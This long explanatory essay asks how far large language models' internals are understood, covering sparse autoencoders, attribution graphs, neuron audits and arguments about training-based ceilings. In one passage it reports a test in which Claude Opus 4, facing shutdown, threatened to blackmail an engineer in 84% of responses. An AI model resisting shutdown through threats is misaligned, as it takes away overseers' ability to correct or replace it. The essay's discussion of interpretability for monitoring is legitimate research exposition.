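Another reason some people think models are already understood is that everyone knows the arithmetic. Trott describes a reviewer who criticised one of his manuscripts because researchers more or less know how transformers work, so there was no need to study how they adjust word meanings to context. Salvaggio writes that "we know how LLMs work", because they associate words in a large vector space.

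This is correct about the arithmetic. Anyone with enough computing power can recompute an output of Olmo 3 from its parameters using ordinary mathematics. But Nanda and Gao are right about the procedure, because a researcher can calculate exactly what an attention head does to a given input without knowing which of the model's abilities depend on it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. The explanation would be true, but nobody would learn from it what the gears are for.

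Andreessen Horowitz's statement is wrong at both levels. Researchers already knew the arithmetic, so recent advances had nothing to resolve there, and they had not worked out the procedures of large models. They had decoded parts of some networks, however, and Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that neural networks are "only kind of a black box".

Confusing the two levels can lead people to conclude that models are unable to do certain things. Salvaggio discusses a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company that planned to shut it down. In 84% of its responses, the model threatened to blackmail the engineer responsible. Salvaggio argues that the model followed statistical patterns in language and cannot reason its way to an ethical choice. He also concedes that "we don't know how the neural nets process all that math".

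The concession undermines the argument, because every output of a language model comes from patterns that training has stored in the parameters, whether the procedure is crude word association or something that deserves to be called reasoning. Knowing that the model works by arithmetic on word vectors therefore doesn't settle what happened in the test. Salvaggio may still be right about that, and the prompt did leave the model little choice except blackmail or shutdown.

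His rule of thumb, that a model most often produces what appears most often in its training data, has a similar weakness. It describes much of what language models write, but it doesn't hold for trained networks in general, because the modular-addition networks learned to answer sums that were not in their training data.

### What people can conclude from opacity

People already rely on systems they do not fully understand. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that climate scientists do not always know which features of their models account for the models' successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder point out that people can trust an instrument such as a microscope without understanding how it works. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it usually produces trustworthy ones.

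Doboszewski and Elder apply this to astronomy, where machine learning could help turn radio-telescope data into images of black holes more quickly. They argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method there only if other methods provide independent checks on the images. If those checks exist, there is little need to make the method itself interpretable.

Sometimes the final result does not depend on the network. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They measured which geometric properties affected its predictions most, found three that stood out, and used them to formulate a conjecture. A proof of such a conjecture is valid or invalid regardless of how the network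 made its predictions.

A good record is less reassuring when conditions change. Ratti gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information in the images. It may do very well on images from the same source and fail on others. Claims about a language model's limits usually concern tasks harder than those in its record, or models that do not exist yet, so past reliability supports these claims only if we have some reason to expect the pattern to continue.

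A network's opacity prevents people from finding out directly whether its individual parts stand for particular things in the world, so they have to look for other evidence. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is sceptical of claims that the parts do, but he says opacity does not show that they don't. Opacity is nevertheless sometimes taken as evidence that there is nothing sophisticated inside a network.

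The same reasoning applies to broader claims about what a model can or cannot do:

| Claim about a large language model | Does opacity support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can derive its behaviour in new situations from its parameters | Yes, at present | A derivation would have to start from the procedure that the parameters carry out, and researchers know only parts of it. They can run the model to see what it does, but only one input at a time. |
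| Nobody knows anything about how it works | No | Developers know the architecture, the arithmetic, the training objective and the data sources. A system is opaque if people lack some of the relevant knowledge, even if they have a great deal of it. |
| It cannot really reason | No | Ruling out a procedure requires evidence about which procedure the model uses. Opacity is no evidence that the model does reason, either. |
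| It might do anything | No | Training and tests give good grounds for expecting some behaviours over others. Being unable to rule out a behaviour by reading the parameters does not make it likely. |
| It has no ceiling | No | A limit can exist before anyone discovers it. A Pizza network with only one circle cannot tell certain sums apart, whether or not anyone has worked out why. Opacity does not show that a limit is near, either. |

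## How much of a large model's internal working can researchers read?

Researchers can now label many of the parts inside a large language model and, for some prompts, trace how those parts combine to produce the next word. They can't yet do this tracing for most of what a model writes, and they disagree about what the parts are. In their field, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out a network's procedure from its parameters and activations.

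### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Some neurons are easy to read. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who examined the neurons of text-processing networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

Other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs (Scott Alexander, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, 2023). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When this one is active, a researcher can't tell from its value alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and switching it off affects the detection of both.

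Language models looked harder to read. In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Nick Cammarata used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone. The team interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or about 5,200, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times.

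### The superposition hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is about cats". If every feature needed its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features, but language models evidently know about far more things than they have neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores the extra features by letting features overlap. Each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

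Two neurons can store three features in this way. Suppose the network gives the features three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in each pair are the activations of the first and second neurons, in that order. To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's current activation by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for A is then 1, while the totals for B and C are −0.5, which count as zero. The network identifies A correctly, even though the first neuron responds to all three features.

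The method goes wrong when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. This error matters little if features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair will coincide once in 10,000 inputs. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks do learn such arrangements when features are rare enough. Extending this result to large language models was a further assumption, though a natural one, since most topics are absent from most texts.

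Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can arise in other ways. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three. In the simplest, a network stores two features in two neurons, along directions at 45° to the neuron axes, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are at right angles and the network can read each feature without interference from the other.

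### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers have to find the directions before they can read anything. Since 2023 their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes a vector of activations x, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

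f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own parameters, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training pushes down a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts.

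In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder that had found A, B and C could rebuild (1, 0) exactly by using A at strength 1. It could also use A at strength 2 and B and C at strength 1 each, because B and C together cancel part of A. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the simpler one. The penalty also leads the autoencoder to understate A slightly. Using A at strength 0.95 leaves an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.095, and the total of 0.0975 is lower than the 0.1 for an exact reconstruction.

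No term in the loss measures whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope that if only a few features are active at a time, those features will be meaningful, and they check by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

### What the method found in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic applied autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and published the study in its online interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers assumed the superposition hypothesis and the related idea that models represent concepts as directions. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model.

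Many features were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. Other features, relevant to safety, concerned deception or dangerous subjects. The researchers called this safety work very preliminary, because a model may represent the idea of lying without lying to anyone.

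On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active, which left roughly 12 million in use. This set was still incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

The unexplained remainder may matter more than its size suggests. Researchers can test this by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made next-token prediction as poor as that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders,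 which could make the damage worse. Bushnaq's figure is a rough extrapolation in an online comment, and Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for such conversions. But Nanda and Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that the usual way of reporting the damage was unsatisfactory, and Gao said it gave misleadingly good numbers.

Single directions also describe some information poorly. *The world inside neural networks*, a research article by the interpretability startup Goodfire, surveys work showing that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, and years of history along a smooth curve. An autoencoder can cover a loop with many separate features, one for each stretch, but a list of those features wouldn't show that they form a loop. The same problem would arise with the angles in the modular-addition network.

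### Tracing one answer from Dallas to Austin

A list of features shows what a model represents at one point in its calculation, but not how the model gets from there to an answer. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using diagrams called attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model.

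Building a graph takes several steps. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's neurons, whose features predict what the neurons in each layer will contribute to later layers. They then run one prompt and record which features are active. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values that the real model used, and add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong. With all this in place, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

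influence of A on B = strength of A × weight of the connection from A to B

The researchers draw the active features as points and the influences as arrows, remove the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings.

Their best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between the two cities. The graph showed that it used both methods. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital and made "Austin" more likely, while a weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin.

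The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state, because an answer based only on the association between Dallas and Austin would not have changed to the capital of California.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even in those cases it captured just a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because they held attention fixed, the graph also does not show why the model attended to "Dallas" and "capital".

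Later work suggests that the replacement features may be unnecessary for examples like this one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through a model's own neurons and reports that an explanation needs no more neurons than autoencoder features. In a task that required the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

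### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

Another group of methods translates activations into words. The oldest, the logit lens, treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and converts them into scores for tokens. In July 2026 Gurnee and others at Anthropic introduced a related tool with their work on what they call J-space. Barez and colleagues list a Jacobian lens among these methods and describe what it decodes as "computational dispositions". A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each later number in a calculation changes when an earlier one changes slightly. The slopes therefore describe how the activations would affect later steps, and those effects need not appear in the next word.

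Outsiders soon tried the tool on open models. In the post *banana in bostrom out paperclip maximization is one token*, a software developer who had started learning about interpretability that February describes using a J-space lens on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The developer entered a description of a superintelligent AI, and paperclips came up within 15 minutes. This is presumably a trace of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

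Such a result is easy to overinterpret. The thought experiment is well known and surely appears in the training data, so it would not be surprising if the model associated superintelligence with paperclips. A word that researchers can read from the activations may also have no effect on what the model does next. In the Dallas experiment, researchers tested for an effect by changing the Texas features, and the model's answer changed. A finding from a lens needs the same kind of test.

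### Checks that autoencoders failed

If autoencoder features reveal what a model has learned, an autoencoder should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Researchers tested this on transformers whose parameters were still random numbers, and the features scored about as well on standard automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models.

This may be because the features partly reflect the text itself. Any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and a random network may preserve this sparsity or even add to it. A feature that responds to every mention of cats may therefore reflect the input more than any computation the model has learned.

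The result reminded some people of a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity when they left out a standard statistical correction. One commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the finding, gave it less weight because researchers had already trained autoencoders on random networks. The commenter agreed with Gao that the field may have gone astray, but for other reasons. The finding shows that a high interpretability score alone cannot establish that a feature came from training, but it does not show that features from trained models are meaningless.

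Autoencoders also give unstable results. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the open model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30% of them were shared between runs. If autoencoders simply found features already present in the model, the starting values should not have made so much difference.

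Barez and colleagues list further problems, including feature splitting and absorption. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the size researchers choose. In absorption, a specific feature encodes part of what a general one would otherwise encode. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" may fail to activate on "short" because the feature for "short" already encodes the first letter, and someone who relied on the general feature's label would miss this exception.

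Alexander describes the effect on the field in a later essay, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God.

Autoencoders also did poorly in practical tests. AxBench is a benchmark that compares ways of detecting concepts in a model and steering its output towards them. Christopher Potts of Stanford notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that autoencoders did worse on it than simple baselines. When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to find one useful direction in the activations. The gap was wider on requests unlike those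 in the examples. In March 2025 the team announced that it would put less work into autoencoders.

Nanda had once hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, he had settled for a more modest goal. Wiblin sums it up as recognising 90% of the concepts in use 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. A detector that good could be valuable for monitoring a model, but it would fall well short of what Nanda and colleagues achieved with modular addition.

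### How many neurons does an explanation need?

Changing a group of neurons and seeing a different answer is stronger evidence than a label, but it can also mislead. In an essay on neurons, Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". With a group of 18 neurons removed, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

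*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much such a demonstration proves, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

In the first experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz then replaced the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, and the preference barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and the model needed that constant signal to answer. Yavuz found no evidence that the signal was related to any particular city, although the first result had made the neurons appear to contain knowledge about capitals.

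The second experiment used two-step questions in three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is, into the full question. The model's response usually changed from the final answer, "Scar", to the intermediate one, "Simba". This happened in 9 of 11 questions for two of the models and 8 of 10 for the third. It never happened with random neurons.

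Most of the neurons were unnecessary. For the *Lion King* question, 4 were enough to change the preference in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In many cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the model's preference, so it is hard to call either one the mechanism. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs a new test.

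Yavuz did not examine Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute the demonstration. The larger model may also be different. But in the first experiment, replacing the values with those from similar questions revealed the problem that the usual check against random neurons did not.

### Are neural networks "already clean"?

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this difficulty came from a mistake about neurons. The essay proposes that most neurons are readable as they are and that researchers need not train a second network to untangle them. He calls it a working hypothesis. It drew attention partly because he had helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron.

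Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. A cat's pointed face contains one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

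He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. As training continues, a neuron acquires new uses related to its existing ones, which can lead to further uses. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think they were unrelated. In superposition, by contrast, a network may combine unrelated features simply because they rarely occur together.

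Cammarata's clearest evidence against superposition also comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated features, a better architecture with the same number of neurons should not have solved the problem so completely. His evidence for language models is a preliminary audit.

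### What the 90% figure measures

The audit estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Most recent models have neurons with two ends because each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate g and a second value u:

activation = [g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)] × u

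If g is strongly negative, the part in brackets is close to zero and the neuron is almost off. If g is 2, that part is 1.76. The activation is then 5.28 when u is 3, and −5.28 when u is −3. The two cases push later layers in opposite directions and may occur in quite different texts.

Many reports set the 90% beside the 1.7% from 2023, but the two figures measure different things:

| | OpenAI project, 2023 | Cammarata, GPT-2 XL | Cammarata, Qwen3-32B |
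|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | A short description had to predict the neuron's activity | One main meaning | One main job, small related offshoots allowed |
| Tools | GPT-4 | AI tools of 2026 | AI tools of 2026 |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Counting poles instead of neurons changes the result by itself. If a neuron responds to Colorado at one end and to socks at the other, it is one neuron with two unrelated meanings but two poles with one meaning each. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and fewer have the same job at both.

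The middle column is the fairest comparison because it covers the same model as the 2023 project. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a rise from 1.7% to 70%. But the standard and the tools both changed, and nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen3-32B figures depend on the thresholds the auditors chose.

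### Objections to the essay

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

An imaginary neuron in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball's sympathetic response to the essay, shows why the definition matters. It responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until one realises that Italy produces all of them. The example supports Cammarata's point that researchers may have given up too early. It also shows a danger, since a determined investigator can find something in common between almost any set of things.

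One neuron Cammarata studied responded mainly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. This evidence is more convincing than a theme invented after the fact, because the decoded addresses could easily have contained other words instead.

The general remedy is to test a description on new text and compare real neurons with meaningless alternatives. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did both in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November. They used AI agents to describe neurons, then tested the descriptions in several ways, including simulating the neurons' activity and composing new inputs for them. Their baselines included random directions in place of neurons. They conclude that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable", although they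 also found cases such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second use for tornadoes.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells interpretability research and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Arora and colleagues had independently reached part of the same conclusion months earlier, finding that neurons were as good a basis as autoencoder features for tracing circuits. Their finding supports studying neurons directly better than the 90% figure does, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a single meaning.

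Even if every neuron had one meaning, some overlap would remain elsewhere in the model. The 1.48-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* has 131,072 neurons, which write their results into vectors of only 2,048 numbers. These vectors are too small to give every neuron's output a separate direction, so later layers have to read the outputs from a mixture. Cammarata's findings about neurons do not settle how later layers do this or what the attention heads contribute.

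Nanda's other objection is that labeling neurons one at a time can miss what they do in combination. In the deliberately absurd example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The same is true of ordinary computation. Features for Texas and for naming a capital together produced "Austin", an answer that neither label contains.

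### From labelled parts to a whole answer

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, raised the same problem for autoencoders in *The Next Five Hurdles* (2024). He thought the field had made great progress on superposition, but he still asked how researchers could get from understandable pieces of a very large model to an understanding of the whole. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do and checking the descriptions. Progress on labels mostly concerns describing the parts.

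The length of a typical answer adds to the difficulty. An attribution graph covers the choice of a single token, and a 500-token reply involves 500 such choices. If the reply is a mathematical proof, an explanation would have to cover why the model chose its approach near the beginning and how that choice affected a step 300 tokens later. The influence might pass through the tokens already written or through earlier activations that the attention heads read. A graph with fixed attention patterns does not explain why the heads attended to particular earlier positions, which may be what needs explaining.

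Small errors also accumulate. Suppose researchers had an account of a model that predicted each next token correctly 99% of the time, given the text so far. If the errors were independent, the chance of predicting every token in a 500-token passage would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. At 99.9% accuracy it would be about 61%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because many wrong predictions would only swap one suitable word for another. But a single wrong prediction about which method the model will try could make the rest of the account useless.

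An explanation of one prompt may also not apply to another. Yavuz's groups of neurons had similar effects on rewordings of the same question, but much weaker effects on other two-step questions. The account of modular addition, by contrast, described one procedure for all 12,769 possible sums. Tigges and colleagues' tests measure whether a description predicts a neuron's activity. A comparable test for a whole behaviour would measure whether the labels and connections together predict what the model writes on prompts that researchers had not used to derive them.

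## Can a ceiling be derived from how a model is built or trained?

Some limits on a language model can be proved from its design, without reading its parameters. Trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what they can't do. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model must assign the same probabilities to the next word in each case. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever its training data and parameter values.

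Transformers escape this limit because they can look much further back. Critics and researchers have proposed other limits for them, some based on the training objective and some on the architecture.

### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument from the training objective is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*, by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

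The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across rope or a coconut, so it replies with something B used to say after similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation because the text does not contain it. The argument is strong because it does not rely on any weakness of neural networks. It applies to the octopus in their thought experiment however clever the octopus is and however long it listens. Similarly, someone who knows no Chinese could not learn what Chinese words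 refer to from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together based on how words combined in the training text. On this view, fluent output isn't evidence of understanding, because readers supply the meaning, as A did when she read meaning into the octopus's compliment.

Bender and Koller claim that the octopus has not learned meaning, and they expect it to fail when asked for advice on catapults. The first claim is true by definition if meaning is a link to things outside language, because the octopus has encountered only messages. The definition does not settle how good its advice would be. For that they argue that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

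But a model can learn a general procedure without understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. The modular-addition networks received numbers only as arbitrary tokens, yet they learned a procedure that worked for sums missing from their training data. Bender and Koller also used arithmetic as an example, arguing that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 had failed to do. GPT-3 was reliably adding two-digit numbers in the same year that they made this argument.

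Their conclusion puts a ceiling on any model trained on text alone. They exempt systems that also learn from photographs, from interaction or from data that labels how pieces of text relate. They also concede that the unit tests in public computer code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, could teach a suitably equipped model something about what programs mean. Many current models learn from images, human ratings and automatically checked answers, and can run code. Further training and tools therefore offer a way past the limit, but longer reasoning alone does not, because it adds no information about the world.

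### What next-word prediction allows

People often say that a language model "only predicts the next word". This describes the model's output and its first training objective, but not the procedure that produces the prediction. The output format does not rule out any kind of text, because the probability of a whole text is always a product of next-token probabilities:

P(text) = P(1st token) × P(2nd token, given the 1st) × P(3rd token, given the first two) × …

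*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that any probability distribution over documents can be expressed as a next-token predictor. If a brilliant mathematician's papers follow some distribution, some next-token predictor would write papers just like them. This equivalence ignores how much computation the probabilities require. A particular architecture may be unable to compute them, but that would be a limit of the architecture rather than of predicting one token at a time.

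The objective doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions either. One example comes from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "D3, C5", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model had eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it learned to predict which moves were allowed rather than which were good.

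Othello-GPT almost always chose a legal move, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. Which moves are legal depends on the colour of the discs, and a single move can flip many discs. Li's team therefore tested whether the model represented the board internally, by training probes to tell from its activations whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for probes trained on a copy of the model with random parameters.

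To check that the model used this information, the team altered its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board could not occur in a real game. Nanda's team found that the representation was simpler than it had first appeared, because the model represented discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white, and linear probes could read them in that form. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples.

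The model's method of updating the board is less tidy. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and others analysed Othello-GPT's neurons and found many that applied a rule to one small part of the board, such as turning over a particular disc when a certain move was just played next to certain other discs. Their best guess was that the model adds up many such local rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single general procedure. A model can therefore represent the board accurately in most positions and still get unusual ones wrong when its rules do not cover them.

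Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences of tokens can produce an internal model of what the sequences describe. This does not refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, since nothing in the training connects "D3" to a physical square. A list of Othello moves also determines the board completely, while ordinary text leaves out much of the world. How well the octopus could advise on catapults depends on how much the messages it learned from reveal about ropes, coconuts and forces. We cannot work that out just from knowing that it was predicting messages.

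### Cropley's ceiling on creativity

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has used next-token prediction to derive a numerical ceiling on the creativity of language models. He claims in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* that their creativity cannot rise above the boundary between everyday amateur and professional work. Dolan (2025) describes the calculation in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*.

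Cropley starts from the standard definition of a creative product, which has to be both effective and novel, and multiplies the two. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it is probable, and for the same reason it is not novel. "Red wrench" would be novel but makes little sense. He assumes that novelty falls in a straight line as effectiveness rises. If both run from 0 to 1 and effectiveness is E, novelty is 1 − E, and

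creativity = E × (1 − E) = 0.25 − (E − 0.5)²

The squared term cannot be negative, so creativity peaks at 0.25, when E is 0.5. When E is 0.9, creativity is only 0.09. The algebra is correct, but the premises are much weaker.

The calculation treats a probable continuation as an effective one, but a right answer to a mathematics problem is fully effective, however rarely a model produces it. The straight line, 1 − E, is also a choice, and Dolan notes that it simplifies ideas from information theory, which usually measures the surprise of an event as −log₂ of its probability. If this measure replaces 1 − E, the product peaks at about 0.53 instead, when the probability is 0.37.

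The weakest step in the argument is the one from single words to whole works. Suppose each token in a 100-token poem had a probability of 0.5, given the words before it. Every token would score the maximum of 0.25, but the probability of the whole poem would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If probability still measured effectiveness, the poem would be almost completely ineffective, and so would a clear recipe of the same length. If effectiveness instead means how well the poem works for readers, token probabilities do not determine it, and it need not fall as novelty rises. A proof, for example, can depend on one very unlikely idea and be predictable in nearly every step after it.

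The formula's ceiling also applies to people. E × (1 − E) is at most 0.25 for any value of E, so no word in a great poet's work would score higher than that if E were a model's probability for the word. Cropley says that human creators can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, but he can say so only by measuring their work in some other way.

Cropley then places 0.25 on a scale of human creativity, at the boundary between "little-c" (everyday) and "Pro-c" (professional) work. He cites studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. Those studies are evidence about the models tested, but they do not establish that 0.25 on a scale of token probabilities corresponds to a particular level of human achievement.

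Cropley presents his result as a ceiling on the whole method. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that expert-level creativity "would require new architecture". But his analysis assumes simple ways of choosing the next token and leaves out prompting strategies and human editing. It therefore does not cover someone who generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the best, which requires no change of architecture. Retraining would not raise the 0.25, because the formula gives the same maximum for every set of probabilities. For the same reason, one cannot infer from it what retraining could achieve. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* reports that the paper did little to settle the wider argument.

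### How much can a transformer compute in one pass?

Arguments from the architecture are stronger because they can use proofs about computation. A transformer with 64 layers performs 64 rounds of processing before it outputs a token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer prompt gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add rounds. Some problems seem to need more rounds as they get longer.

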